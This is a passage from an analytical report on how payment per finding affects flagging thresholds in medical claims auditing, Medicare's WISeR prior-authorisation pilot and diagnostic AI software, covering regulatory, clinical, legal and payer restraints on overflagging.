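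## Fees paid per finding: audits, diagnosis codes and claims screening

Fees per flag give the strongest reason to lower a threshold. They are rare in diagnostic software but more common in checking medical bills and records. Medicare pays some companies a share of the money they recover from hospitals, and others a share of the spending they prevent. Private insurers have paid companies to find extra diagnoses in patients' records. These companies mostly read documents instead of scans, but like developers of diagnostic software, they decide how strong the evidence must be before they raise a flag.

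### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare pays most claims without reviewing the medical record. Since a trial began in 2005, private companies called recovery auditors have checked paid claims for errors. Medicare's other contractors have usually worked on a fixed budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program*. Congress required CMS to pay recovery auditors a contingency fee instead, typically a percentage of each sum they recover. Critics said this encouraged the auditors to deny claims aggressively.

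The first national contracts set fees of between 9% and 12.5%, so an auditor that recovered a $10,000 payment earned $900 to $1,250. According to CMS's *Current Programs*, auditors also earn the fee when they find that Medicare paid too little. Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress* reports that auditors corrected $3.75 billion of payments in the 2013 fiscal year, of which only $102 million was money that Medicare owed to providers. This imbalance isn't good evidence of bias, because hospitals already have a strong incentive to avoid billing too little.

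Many disputes concerned short hospital stays. The auditor would accept that the patient needed treatment but decide that the hospital should have given it as outpatient care, for which Medicare usually pays less. Reasonable doctors can disagree about such cases, so a false flag is harder to define here than on a scan. Published figures for how often providers won their appeals vary widely:

| Appeals counted | Share that providers won |
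|---|---|
| All providers, 2013 (CMS) | 18.1% |
| Hospital claims, 2015 (CMS) | 22% |
| Hospital claims, 2016 (CMS) | 38% |
| Formal appeals, as reported by hospitals | 62% |

HFMA (2018) gives the middle two figures, and RevCycleIntelligence, a trade news site, gives the last. Part of the disagreement is probably about what to count. In 2013, providers appealed 500,629 findings at the first level, about 31% of all findings against them, but filed 836,849 appeals across all levels. If CMS counted a claim again each time it moved up a level, providers' roughly 151,000 wins come to 18% of appeals, 30% of the claims appealed and 9% of all findings. In that case, auditors' defenders could correctly cite the 9% and hospitals the 30%.

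CMS also argues that a finding overturned on appeal doesn't prove that the auditor made a mistake. A hospital may, for example, produce records on appeal that the auditor never saw. A finding that nobody appeals isn't necessarily correct either, because a small claim may not be worth the expense of fighting. In 2016, 43% of hospitals reported spending more than $10,000 on the audits, and another 24% reported spending more than $25,000.

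### What returning the fee achieves

During the trial, an auditor that lost at the first level of appeal had to return its fee, but one that lost at a later level could keep it. Part B Insider's *RACs Can No Longer Keep Fees After Losing Appeals, CMS Says* reports that CMS changed the rule to require auditors to return the fee if they lose at any level.

This kind of clawback is a weak deterrent to doubtful findings. Suppose a $10,000 claim carries a 12% fee, or $1,200, and the auditor has already read the record. If the auditor accepts the claim, it earns nothing. If it flags the claim and the hospital wins on appeal, the auditor returns the $1,200 and loses only the cost of defending the finding. So flagging pays whenever the finding has a reasonable chance of surviving. If the auditor had to return the fee and pay a further $1,200, it would expect to gain only from findings that were more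 likely than not to survive.

The auditor also keeps the fee on a wrong finding if nobody appeals. If providers had appealed about 61% of wrong findings, twice the average appeal rate in 2013, and won every time, auditors would still have kept their fees on the other 39%.

CMS later tightened the terms by postponing the fee until a claim had passed the second level of appeal. A contract described by AAPC, a medical coders' association, also set a target of fewer than 10% of findings overturned at the first level of appeal. For each percentage point below that, the auditor's fee rises by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 15% to 15.1%. On $10 million of recoveries, each increase is worth $10,000, about as much as the fees on seven $10,000 claims. An auditor would therefore drop only a few doubtful findings to earn the bonus.

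Limiting what auditors could review had a much larger effect. From late 2013 CMS largely stopped them from challenging short hospital stays, while introducing a clearer rule for when a stay was justified. According to LaPointe, the programme returned about $1.6 billion to Medicare after expenses in 2014 and $142 million in 2015, a fall of 91%.

### What the audits saved

The audits may have done more good than harm even though their findings were often reversed. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2024) compared neighbouring hospitals on either side of a border between two auditors' regions, where one auditor was more aggressive than the other. It found that each dollar Medicare spent on monitoring saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made, not from money auditors reclaimed.

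Shi also used the new rule on short stays to study patients' health. The rule generally treats an admission as justified if the doctor expects it to last past two midnights. A patient who arrives at 12:30 a.m. must therefore be expected to stay almost two days, compared with just over one day for a patient who arrives at 11:30 p.m. Hospitals became less likely to admit patients who arrived just after midnight, and Shi found no evidence that this harmed them. This suggests that the audits mainly deterred admissions of little value.

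Hospitals had to spend money to comply, mostly at the start and partly on software that helps judge whether an admission is necessary. An earlier draft of the study, *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (2021), estimated that they spent $173 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved.

These results are good evidence that a fee per finding can pay for useful checking. They don't show that the auditors set the right standard, because hospitals might have changed their admissions just as much in response to fewer, better-founded findings. The fee also matches the benefit poorly, because auditors earn nothing for deterring admissions, which produced most of the savings, and they have less to find when a hospital improves its billing.

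### Extra diagnoses in private Medicare plans

Medicare patients can choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage, instead of the government's programme. Medicare pays the plan a fixed sum for each member, which is higher for members with serious conditions. This adjustment stops plans from profiting simply by enrolling healthy people, but it also rewards them for recording more illness.

Independent Health, an insurer in New York State, owned DxID, a company that searched members' old records for diagnoses that nobody had reported to Medicare. DxID also sent doctors questions to get support for adding those diagnoses, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Medicare Advantage Provider to Pay Up To $98M* (2024). It sold the service to other plans too. KFF Health News' *In Settling Fraud Case, New York Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* reports the government's allegation that DxID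 kept up to 20% of the money it generated. At that rate, if a new diagnosis brought a plan $3,000 more, DxID could earn up to $600, leaving the plan at least $2,400.

DxID's chief executive allegedly told plans, "There is no upfront fee, we don't get paid until you get paid". DxID's fee therefore depended on Medicare's payment, and Medicare usually paid without checking whether the patient had the condition. A false diagnosis earned DxID as much as a true one unless someone discovered it. A doctor paid per scan must at least perform the scan, whereas DxID was paid for the finding itself.

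In December 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Independent Health had agreed to pay up to $98 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly submitted invalid diagnoses. Only $34.5 million was certain, because the rest depended on the insurer's ability to pay, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). The former chief executive agreed to pay another $2 million, and the insurer accepted five years of outside audits. The chief executive's lawyer said the settlement was not an admission of liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

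The allegations came from Teresa Ross, a former employee of a Washington State health plan that had paid DxID to review its records. Ross sued in 2012, but the government joined the case only in 2021, when DxID was already closing. A hospital that loses money to a recovery auditor has a reason to appeal, but a plan that hires a company like DxID shares the proceeds of a false finding. Medicare loses the money, and the patient may never hear of the diagnosis.

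The case doesn't show that the percentage fee caused the invalid codes, because Independent Health owned DxID and would have gained from extra codes even if it had paid the staff a salary. The larger incentive was Medicare's payment to the plan, and the fee passed part of that payment on to DxID. The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that more than 99% of plans' reviews of old records nationwide added diagnoses and hardly any removed them. If plans had looked as hard for invalid diagnoses as for missing ones, they would surely have removed more.

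### WISeR's share of averted spending

In January 2026, CMS began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. It covers traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. A technology company in each state reviews requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. The pilot targets 41 services, of which steroid injections for back pain are the most common, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

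A doctor can ask for approval in advance, which insurers call prior authorisation, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. CMS encourages the companies to use AI, but a clinician has to review every refusal. A company earns nothing for an approval. For a refusal that stands, CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment as

benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

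The benchmark is Medicare's average spending in the state on an encounter that includes the service, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the rate at which Medicare's ordinary contractors refused that service as unnecessary in 2025, so that companies aren't paid for savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on measures such as accuracy and speed. If the benchmark were $1,000 and the discount 5%, a company would earn $237.50 for a refusal at the highest quality score and $213.75 at the lowest. For a claim reviewed after treatment, the actual amount refused replaces the benchmark.

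CMS has included several safeguards against wrongful refusals:

- The company loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if an appeal succeeds later.
- Doctors can resubmit as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each review. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this rewards getting the first decision right.
- CMS audits decisions, and it can withhold payment or remove a company that performs badly.
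- Doctors with at least 10 requests and an approval rate of 90% can become exempt from review.

The financial safeguards depend on doctors resubmitting wrongly refused requests. Suppose each clinician review costs the company $50, software can approve a request for almost nothing, and resubmitted requests that were wrongly refused always succeed. A wrongful refusal costs the company $50 at once and another $50 if the doctor resubmits. If the doctor gives up, the company is paid $237.50. Leaving aside audits and quality scores, wrongful refusals make money if doctors abandon more than about 35% of them. The incentive is strongest for expensive treatments. For a service with a benchmark of $10,000, the payment is $2,375 and the threshold falls to about 4%.

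Doctors may well give up that often. In Medicare Advantage, where prior authorisation is routine, patients and doctors appealed only about one refusal in ten in 2024, though they won about four in five of those appeals. Appeals are harder to start under WISeR, because doctors can't appeal a refused request directly. They must first treat the patient, submit a claim and have Medicare reject it. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, so appeals can't correct the wrongful refusals that do the most harm.

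Companies can also refuse a request because of a technical error or missing documents. If the doctor doesn't correct the problem, the company can be paid for preventing care that the patient needed.

### The first year of WISeR

The first study of the pilot, by Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, compared the six states with the rest of the country. During the first six months, back injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall, so the pilot probably caused the drop. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*, the effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, and the effect on the other targeted services shrank from 21% to 18%.

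Neprash said that the study could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The effect on injections faded, which suggests that paperwork and a disorderly start caused part of the early fall. If so, some patients probably went without injections, or waited for them, for reasons unrelated to medical need.

Letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March support this, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Genzeon, the New Jersey company, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Ohio company's online portal opened late. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start.

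The payment formula doesn't explain these delays, because a request that sits in a backlog earns the company nothing. The refusals are more suspicious. CMS told Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington State, that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Records obtained by EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for them, show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. In Texas the companies initially approved 62% of requests, and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, a sleep medicine association. The national approval rate in Medicare Advantage was 92%.

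These comparisons are weaker than they look. Medicare Advantage plans review all kinds of care, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected many were unnecessary, so a higher refusal rate could be appropriate. Counts of refusals also conflict. EFF reports more than 20,000 by two companies in three months, while *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 by two companies, based on records from the same lawsuit. CMS could find out whether the payment formula affects decisions by paying the company in one state a fixed fee per review and comparing its decisions with the other companies' on the same sample of requests.

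The money at stake is modest so far. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that the services the model targets make up a small share of Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' care. Most of that spending is on skin substitutes for wounds. Their cost has risen mainly because of higher prices, which prior authorisation doesn't affect.

Congress may end the pilot anyway. In July 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a bill that would bar spending on the pilot. That bill stalled, and the temporary funding law that kept the pilot running expires on December 11.

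### Who pays for a false flag

| | Recovery auditors | DxID | WISeR companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for | A payment corrected | A payment increased by an added diagnosis | A request or claim refused |
| Cost of a false flag falls on | The hospital | Medicare | The patient, and the doctor who loses the income |
| Return of the fee | After a lost appeal at any level | No routine appeal that would trigger it | After a successful resubmission or appeal |
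| Who can challenge the flag | The hospital | A whistleblower or government auditor | The doctor or patient, with CMS audits as a backstop |

Clawback works best when the party harmed by a false flag knows about it and has the resources to contest it. Hospitals meet these conditions fairly well, and they forced auditors to give up a substantial number of fees. Clawback is poorly suited to a patient with back pain, who can't easily judge whether a refusal was justified and whose doctor may have little to gain from spending an hour contesting the refusal of a $300 injection.

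None of these cases compares companies paid per finding with similar companies paid a fixed sum, so they don't directly measure how a fee per finding changes the number of false findings. They do show that such fees are used in practice with penalties much smaller than the harm a false finding can do. Under all three fees, a false flag costs the company roughly nothing at worst, so the company has little reason to hold back in doubtful cases.

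Whether overflagging leads to too much or too little care also depends on what the company is looking for. WISeR companies flag care as unnecessary, so their overflagging leads to too little. A payer worried about excessive follow-up from diagnostic software might hire a similar company to refuse some of it, but the two incentives would cancel out only if the company refused follow-up for the same patients the software had wrongly flagged. If it refused it for patients whose doctors were least willing to resubmit, some healthy people would still have needless biopsies and some sick people would go without needed ones.

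## What restrains overflagging

Premise 5 is that existing restraints are too weak to cancel the incentives described so far. Clawback does little to stop claims reviewers from raising doubtful flags, but diagnostic software faces other checks, from regulators, doctors, hospitals, courts and payers. Only the regulator reviews the threshold before the software flags any patient.

### Clearance at a tested threshold

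Most image-reading programs need FDA clearance before a company can sell them in the United States. Developers usually get it by showing that their program is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. They report their program's sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold, which the FDA calls an operating point.

In May 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared an Aidoc program that flags suspected aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Aidoc tested it on 509 scans from five American sites. Sensitivity and specificity both had to exceed 80%, even at the low end of their confidence intervals, and the program passed at five different settings. The positive predictive value at the default setting was 24.7%, which implies that about 2.5% of scans in ordinary use would show a dissection. At that rate, 10,000 scans would include 250 dissections:

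| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Dissections found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 95.6% | 88.2% | 239 | 1,150 |
| Second | 94.1% | 89.8% | 235 | 990 |
| Default | 92.7% | 92.8% | 232 | 700 |
| Fourth | 89.3% | 94.7% | 223 | 520 |
| Most specific | 86.3% | 97.7% | 216 | 220 |

One hospital could get five times as many false alarms as another using the same cleared program. Moving from the default to the most sensitive setting adds about 60 false alarms for each extra dissection found. That could easily be worth it, because dissections kill quickly and a flag only moves the scan up the queue for a radiologist who would read it anyway. But the test Aidoc had to pass doesn't address this trade-off.

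The 80% goals also applied to an Aidoc program for brain aneurysms and, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, to a program that examines diabetic patients' eyes without a doctor. Clinical experts agreed on the figures for the eye program in an FDA-led process. The best threshold varies with the disease, so the same minimums are unlikely to suit three such different diseases. The minimums rule out very poor settings but leave developers a wide choice of settings that meet them.

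A developer can also change what counts as a true case. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a new version of the aneurysm program that flags aneurysms of 3 mm or more, instead of only those above 5 mm. A flag on a 4 mm aneurysm now counts as correct. Doctors usually monitor small aneurysms with repeat scans instead of operating, so the change probably creates follow-up services, and sensitivity and specificity don't measure whether patients benefit from them. Aidoc also added three optional settings to this version that raise fewer false alarms than the default. A developer trying only to maximise flags would have little reason to offer them.

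### Changing the threshold after clearance

A developer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans. The developer describes each change, the tests it will run and the results that would count as a pass. If the FDA approves the plan and the update passes, the developer can release it without a new clearance. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that this can bring improvements to market considerably sooner.

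The December 2024 version of the guidance includes several safeguards against a gradual increase in flags. The FDA expects developers to compare each update with the original version as well as the previous one. If they compared it only with the previous one, a program could lose one percentage point of specificity in each of five updates, and each loss would look minor. Developers also have to abandon changes that fail their tests, update the product's labelling and tell users how its performance has changed.

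Two hypothetical examples in the same text differ on false alarms. In one, a developer retrains an intensive-care monitor to raise fewer false alarms, provided that its sensitivity stays within a set margin. In the other, a developer increases the sensitivity of software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes, with no stated limit on extra false alarms. The FDA warns that its examples leave out much of the detail a real plan needs, and elsewhere it asks developers how they will keep a gain in sensitivity from lowering specificity too much. Whether a plan caps false alarms therefore depends on what the developer proposes and what the FDA's reviewers accept.

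### Thresholds outside the regulator's view

A 2016 law exempts from clearance certain software that doesn't analyse images and that lets doctors check the basis for its advice. Hospitals also build their own models. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic hospitals develop and use. Gottlieb thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

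An alert sold without regulatory clearance can be very inaccurate. Epic, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, sold an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The alert went off in 18% of the stays and still missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

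Some developers let hospitals set the threshold, which helps if the default doesn't suit their patients. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of applying a chest X-ray program to a year of X-rays from a Munich hospital. Some of its authors work for the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers. For fluid around the lungs in outpatients, the default threshold found only 47% of cases. For nodules in inpatients, it flagged 39% of all X-rays, while a higher threshold flagged 22% without missing any more nodules in the sample that a radiologist checked. The default was therefore too strict for one condition and too loose for the other, which looks more like poor fit than a strategy to raise revenue.

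Rudolph and colleagues' method for choosing thresholds has its own bias. They lowered the threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would raise the share of X-rays flagged by more than one point. At that point, the extra flags find disease no more often than flagging X-rays at random would, as with the extra flags between thresholds A and B in the earlier example. They treat this as the upper limit of justifiable flagging. A hospital that used it as a target would overflag for most conditions.

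*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that setting a separate threshold for each manufacturer's machines cut the share of mammograms the software flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, with about as many cancers detected. But many hospitals can't make such adjustments. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial chest X-ray tools at their default settings because adjustable thresholds weren't available for both.

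Letting users choose how readily software flags is an old idea. An upgrade to R2 Technology's mammography software let radiologists set their own balance between sensitivity and false marks, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Mammography CAD upgrade provides users flexibility*. Worthy (2010) counted nine combinations of settings. A user told Worthy that most marks would be unimportant but "I can ignore those false positives".

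### Doctors as a filter

A low threshold would waste little more than doctors' time if they reliably dismissed false flags, and they do dismiss many. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts in prescribing software. Doctors were right to override many of those alerts, but people who see mostly false alarms also start to ignore true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

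Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and rely too much on AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to 46%. This was a laboratory test with deliberately wrong suggestions, so the results probably exaggerate the problem in clinics, but they show that a doctor's review can't be counted on to remove false flags.

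A system that works without a doctor has to be set more cautiously. Developers have tuned programs that report normal chest X-rays by themselves to a sensitivity above 99%, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. At that setting, specificity fell to between 28% and 67%, so the programs still sent a third or more of healthy people's X-rays to a radiologist, perhaps with a flag that biased the reading.

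### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, a few of which turn into cancer over many years, and others are harmless. Detection software marks anything in the video that looks like a polyp.

Doctors are good at filtering out plainly false marks. Cesare Hassan and colleagues (2020) counted about 27 such marks per colonoscopy, mostly folds in the bowel wall, and found that dismissing them added only about 1% to the time spent examining the bowel. Harmless polyps are harder to filter out because they are real polyps, and doctors often remove them to be safe.

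The table shows average results from randomised trials. The first four rows come from a 2024 meta-analysis of 44 trials, summarised in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. The last row comes from a meta-analysis of 21 trials by Hassan and colleagues (2023). Advanced growths are those most likely to become cancer.

| Per 1,000 colonoscopies | Without software | With software | Difference |
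|---|---|---|---|
| People with any polyp found | 479 | 561 | +82 |
| People with an adenoma found | 367 | 447 | +80 |
| People with an advanced growth found | 115 | 127 | +12 |
| Adenomas found | 780 | 980 | +200 |
| Harmless polyps removed | 340 | 520 | +180 |

Doctors with the software removed almost as many extra harmless polyps as they found extra adenomas, and few of the extra patients had an advanced growth. The gains in detection also vary between products, according to *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, which pooled 48 trials. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, a trial in Europe and Canada, experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. With the software, they also found more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy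 to miss and can turn into cancer, but that result was barely statistically significant.

*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,356 people. Detection rose significantly only in the subgroup whose stool test had shown blood, and the increase came from tiny adenomas. Under American guidelines, these findings led to earlier or more frequent repeat colonoscopies.

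Guideline panels have struggled to decide whether widely sold colonoscopy software overflags. The American Gastroenterological Association (2025) estimated that over ten years the software would prevent 11 cancers and 2 deaths per 10,000 people, while putting 635 more people on intensive surveillance, or about 58 for each cancer prevented. The association made no recommendation either way, and a panel convened by the *BMJ* the same year weakly recommended against routine use. Dozens of trials haven't settled the question, because the answer depends on how much patients mind extra colonoscopies.

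In some countries, payment may encourage doctors to remove doubtful polyps. Medicare credits a doctor with about 40% more work for a colonoscopy that removes a polyp with a wire snare than for one that removes nothing. Further polyps removed the same way earn nothing extra, so the added income comes from the 82 additional people per 1,000 who have at least one polyp. A laboratory then charges to examine the tissue, and some patients return sooner for surveillance. Doctors' adenoma detection rate is also a standard measure of their quality, so a doctor who leaves a doubtful polyp alone may lose income and lower that score. The trials didn't compare doctors who were paid in different ways, so nobody knows how much payment affects these decisions.

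Doctors may also come to depend on the software. After four Polish centres introduced it, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025). The study was observational, so patients may have differed between the two periods. But if the effect is real, hospitals will find the software harder to switch off, even if it raises many false alarms.

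### Hospitals that test the software or switch it off

A hospital can test a program on its own past scans and refuse to buy it if it raises too many false alarms. It can also stop using a program it already has. The University of Michigan switched off Epic's sepsis alert in April 2020, when the arrival of Covid patients caused a surge of false alerts.

Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found that about 61% of American hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated their accuracy on local data. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were better able to do so. A hospital also needs staff to label enough cases, since a test with only ten sick patients can't distinguish 85% sensitivity from 92%.

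Hospitals are most willing to test programs when false alarms waste their doctors' time. A hospital that profits from follow-up might instead prefer the program that raises more flags.

### Whether payment for use makes products better

Dai and Abramoff argue in *Toward a science of scaling medical artificial intelligence* that payment can itself improve quality. They expect developers to keep improving good systems if payers reward their wide and appropriate use. As an example of what happens without payment, they cite Pear Therapeutics, which made therapeutic software and collapsed because too few insurers paid for it, despite regulatory approval and evidence that patients benefited. Abramoff has a financial interest in the question because he founded Digital Diagnostics, which sells the IDx-DR eye exam.

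Developers need revenue to maintain their products, since a developer close to bankruptcy is unlikely to retrain a program that has become less accurate. With a fee per analysis, developers also lose revenue when doctors stop using their programs.

But the argument holds only if use falls when quality falls. Use of computer-aided mammography kept growing after unfavourable results, and in Dai's own model with Elodie Adida, providers use even a poor tool if the fee is high enough.

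Dai and Abramoff partly address this by suggesting an assessment body that would specify in advance what evidence of benefit a developer needs before being paid. That condition makes the argument much stronger, but most of the restraint on overflagging then comes from the evidence requirement. The fee mainly makes it worthwhile for developers to meet that requirement.

### Kickbacks, false claims and missed cases

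The US Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay for referrals or orders that a federal health programme will cover. It applies to companies that the Stark law, which focuses on doctors' own financial interests, does not reach. Prosecutors used it against Practice Fusion for selling influence over a pain alert. It could also be used if a developer gave a hospital free software in return for paid analyses, or paid doctors for each scan they sent.

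Contracts with a fixed annual fee at market value can qualify for legal protection from kickback charges, but fees that vary with the volume of referrals generally don't. Such variable fees aren't automatically illegal, so the law makes per-use deals riskier without banning them. It doesn't stop a developer from choosing a low flagging threshold because its customers like the result, since nobody has paid for a referral.

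Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly bills it for unnecessary care, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf for a share of the recovery. Proving that the care was unnecessary is difficult because a hospital that biopsies a flagged patient can point to the flag as its reason. In 2019 a federal appeals court held, in a case against the hospice company AseraCare, that a reasonable disagreement between doctors doesn't by itself make a claim false, although other courts have been less strict. Prosecutors would probably need memos showing that someone set the flagging threshold to increase revenue.

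Fear of lawsuits over missed cases works against these restraints. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if software had flagged the bleed, compared with 56% if the radiologist had used no software. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another scan instead of dismissing a doubtful flag, though jurors were less harsh after learning how often the software's flags were false.

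Developers face a similar asymmetry. Suppose that each missed case costs the developer an average of $3,000 in legal claims and that false alarms cost it nothing. In the earlier example, threshold A misses 15 cases, for an expected cost of $45,000, and threshold B misses 8, for $24,000. A developer that sells flat licences would save $21,000 by choosing B, even though its fee doesn't rise with use. Overflagging alone is therefore weak evidence that per-use payment is the cause. Comparing the program with similar ones sold on a flat licence would be much more informative.

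### What payers can see

Payers can require approval beforehand, look for unusual billing, and limit which patients they cover for a service, as Medicare does for plaque analysis. Restricting software to sicker patients prevents some overuse and reduces the number of false alarms for each true case.

None of these checks reveals the flagging threshold. If a developer lowers it, the number of analyses on the claims stays the same, and only follow-up rises. A payer could look for this by comparing how often analysed patients have another scan or a biopsy at hospitals that use the same program. The payer would need to know which program each hospital used and how sick its patients were. Prior approval for the follow-up is also a weak check if the reviewer accepts the flag as grounds for approval.

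Medicare's recent attempt to restrict remote monitoring shows how hard it can be to limit even volume. Patients use devices such as blood pressure cuffs at home, the devices send readings to a medical practice, and the practice bills Medicare, typically every month. Many practices pay outside companies to run the service. Medicare's spending on remote monitoring grew from about $15 million in 2019 to more than $500 million in 2024, according to the health department's inspector general, who also found that many patients hadn't received every part of the service.

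In its *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (July 2026), CMS proposed to pay for remote patient monitoring only when the practice's own clinical staff did it. It also proposed to require an initial visit with the patient, and to revise the rates because the devices might cost less than it had assumed. Holland & Hart's *Proposed CMS CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule Rule Tightens RPM Requirements* (2026) links the proposal to the inspector general's concerns about programme integrity.

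The ban on outside companies would remove a business whose income depends on enrolling more patients. It would also stop useful monitoring by small practices that can't afford their own staff for it. Zionts (2026), in *Many Medicare Patients Could Lose Access to Remote Monitoring Devices*, reported fears that access would fall sharply, as well as critics' view that the services get too little oversight.

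After protests from the virtual care industry, CMS delayed the ban from January 2027 to January 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). NCPA (2026), a trade group for pharmacists, called the delay a victory. In the same November rule, CMS cut doctors' pay by more than it had proposed (Landi, 2026, *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts*). It evidently found it easier to reduce fees for everyone than to exclude one kind of seller immediately.

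Even if the ban takes effect, it won't change the blood pressure at which the system sends an alert. A practice that employs its own staff and earns a monthly fee can set that level wherever it likes.

### Which restraints reach the threshold

| Restraint | Effect on thresholds | Effect on volume | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device clearance | Excludes very poor settings | Little | The wide range above the minimums, and software that needs no clearance |
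| Doctors' review of flags | Indirect, through complaints | Limits follow-up | Follow-up earns money, or doctors fear blame |
| Hospital testing | Direct, if the hospital can adjust the setting | Can end use altogether | Few staff to run tests, or income from follow-up |
| Anti-kickback and false-claims law | Only if someone pays for the design or bills knowingly | Deters bought referrals | Thresholds that doctors can defend |
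| Liability for missed cases | Pushes them lower | Raises follow-up | It adds to overflagging |
| Coverage rules, prior approval and billing limits | Almost none | Direct | Industry pressure, and useful care lost along with the rest |

Premise 5 is easier to defend for thresholds than for volume. Payers have repeatedly reduced volume when they were willing to, as with imaging and short hospital stays, though often slowly and with some loss of useful care. Only clearance and hospital testing act directly on thresholds, and clearance allows a wide range of them.

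The best protection against overflagging is probably that false alarms annoy the people who have to deal with them. That protection is weak in clinics that earn money from follow-up, and the other restraints are not strict enough to compensate there.

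## Other ways to pay for AI

Few existing restraints affect a program's flagging threshold, so a payment method that gave nobody a reason to lower it would be valuable. Parikh and Helmchen describe five options that payers could use instead of or alongside per-use fees. Payers could decline to pay separately for AI, pay for outcomes, promise a prize or purchase before a tool exists, pay extra for new tools for a limited time, or pay more for tools that work well across hospitals and patient groups.

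Other options are flat licences, capitation, shared savings and a per-use price that falls as volume grows. These methods differ in how much use they encourage, where they push the threshold, whether they lead hospitals to adopt useful tools, and how people can game them.

### Licences and bundled payments

If payers don't pay separately for AI, a hospital has to pay for the software out of its existing revenue. Parikh and Helmchen think hospitals may judge a tool's value better than payers can, and respond faster to new products. Suppose a program costs $30 a scan and, for every 50 scans, shortens one hospital stay by a day that would have cost $2,000. It saves an average of $40 a scan, so a hospital on bundled payment should buy it. If the program instead prevents disability years later, the hospital loses $30 a scan and probably won't buy it, even if patients would benefit greatly.

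Hospitals seem to reason this way. One expert interviewed for *Enabling Physicians to Make an Informed Adoption Decision on Artificial Intelligence Applications* said that a hospital could calculate how many more patients it could treat if stays were 24 hours shorter, and that it wouldn't change its investment decisions without such proof.

A bundled payment's effect on the flagging threshold depends on whether follow-up happens during the hospital stay or after discharge. The bundle covers tests during the stay, so the hospital wants few false alarms that prolong the stay. Visits and scans after discharge usually earn separate fees, so a program that flags small lung nodules on inpatients' scans could still be profitable at a low threshold. A hospital can also game the bundle by postponing tests until after discharge.

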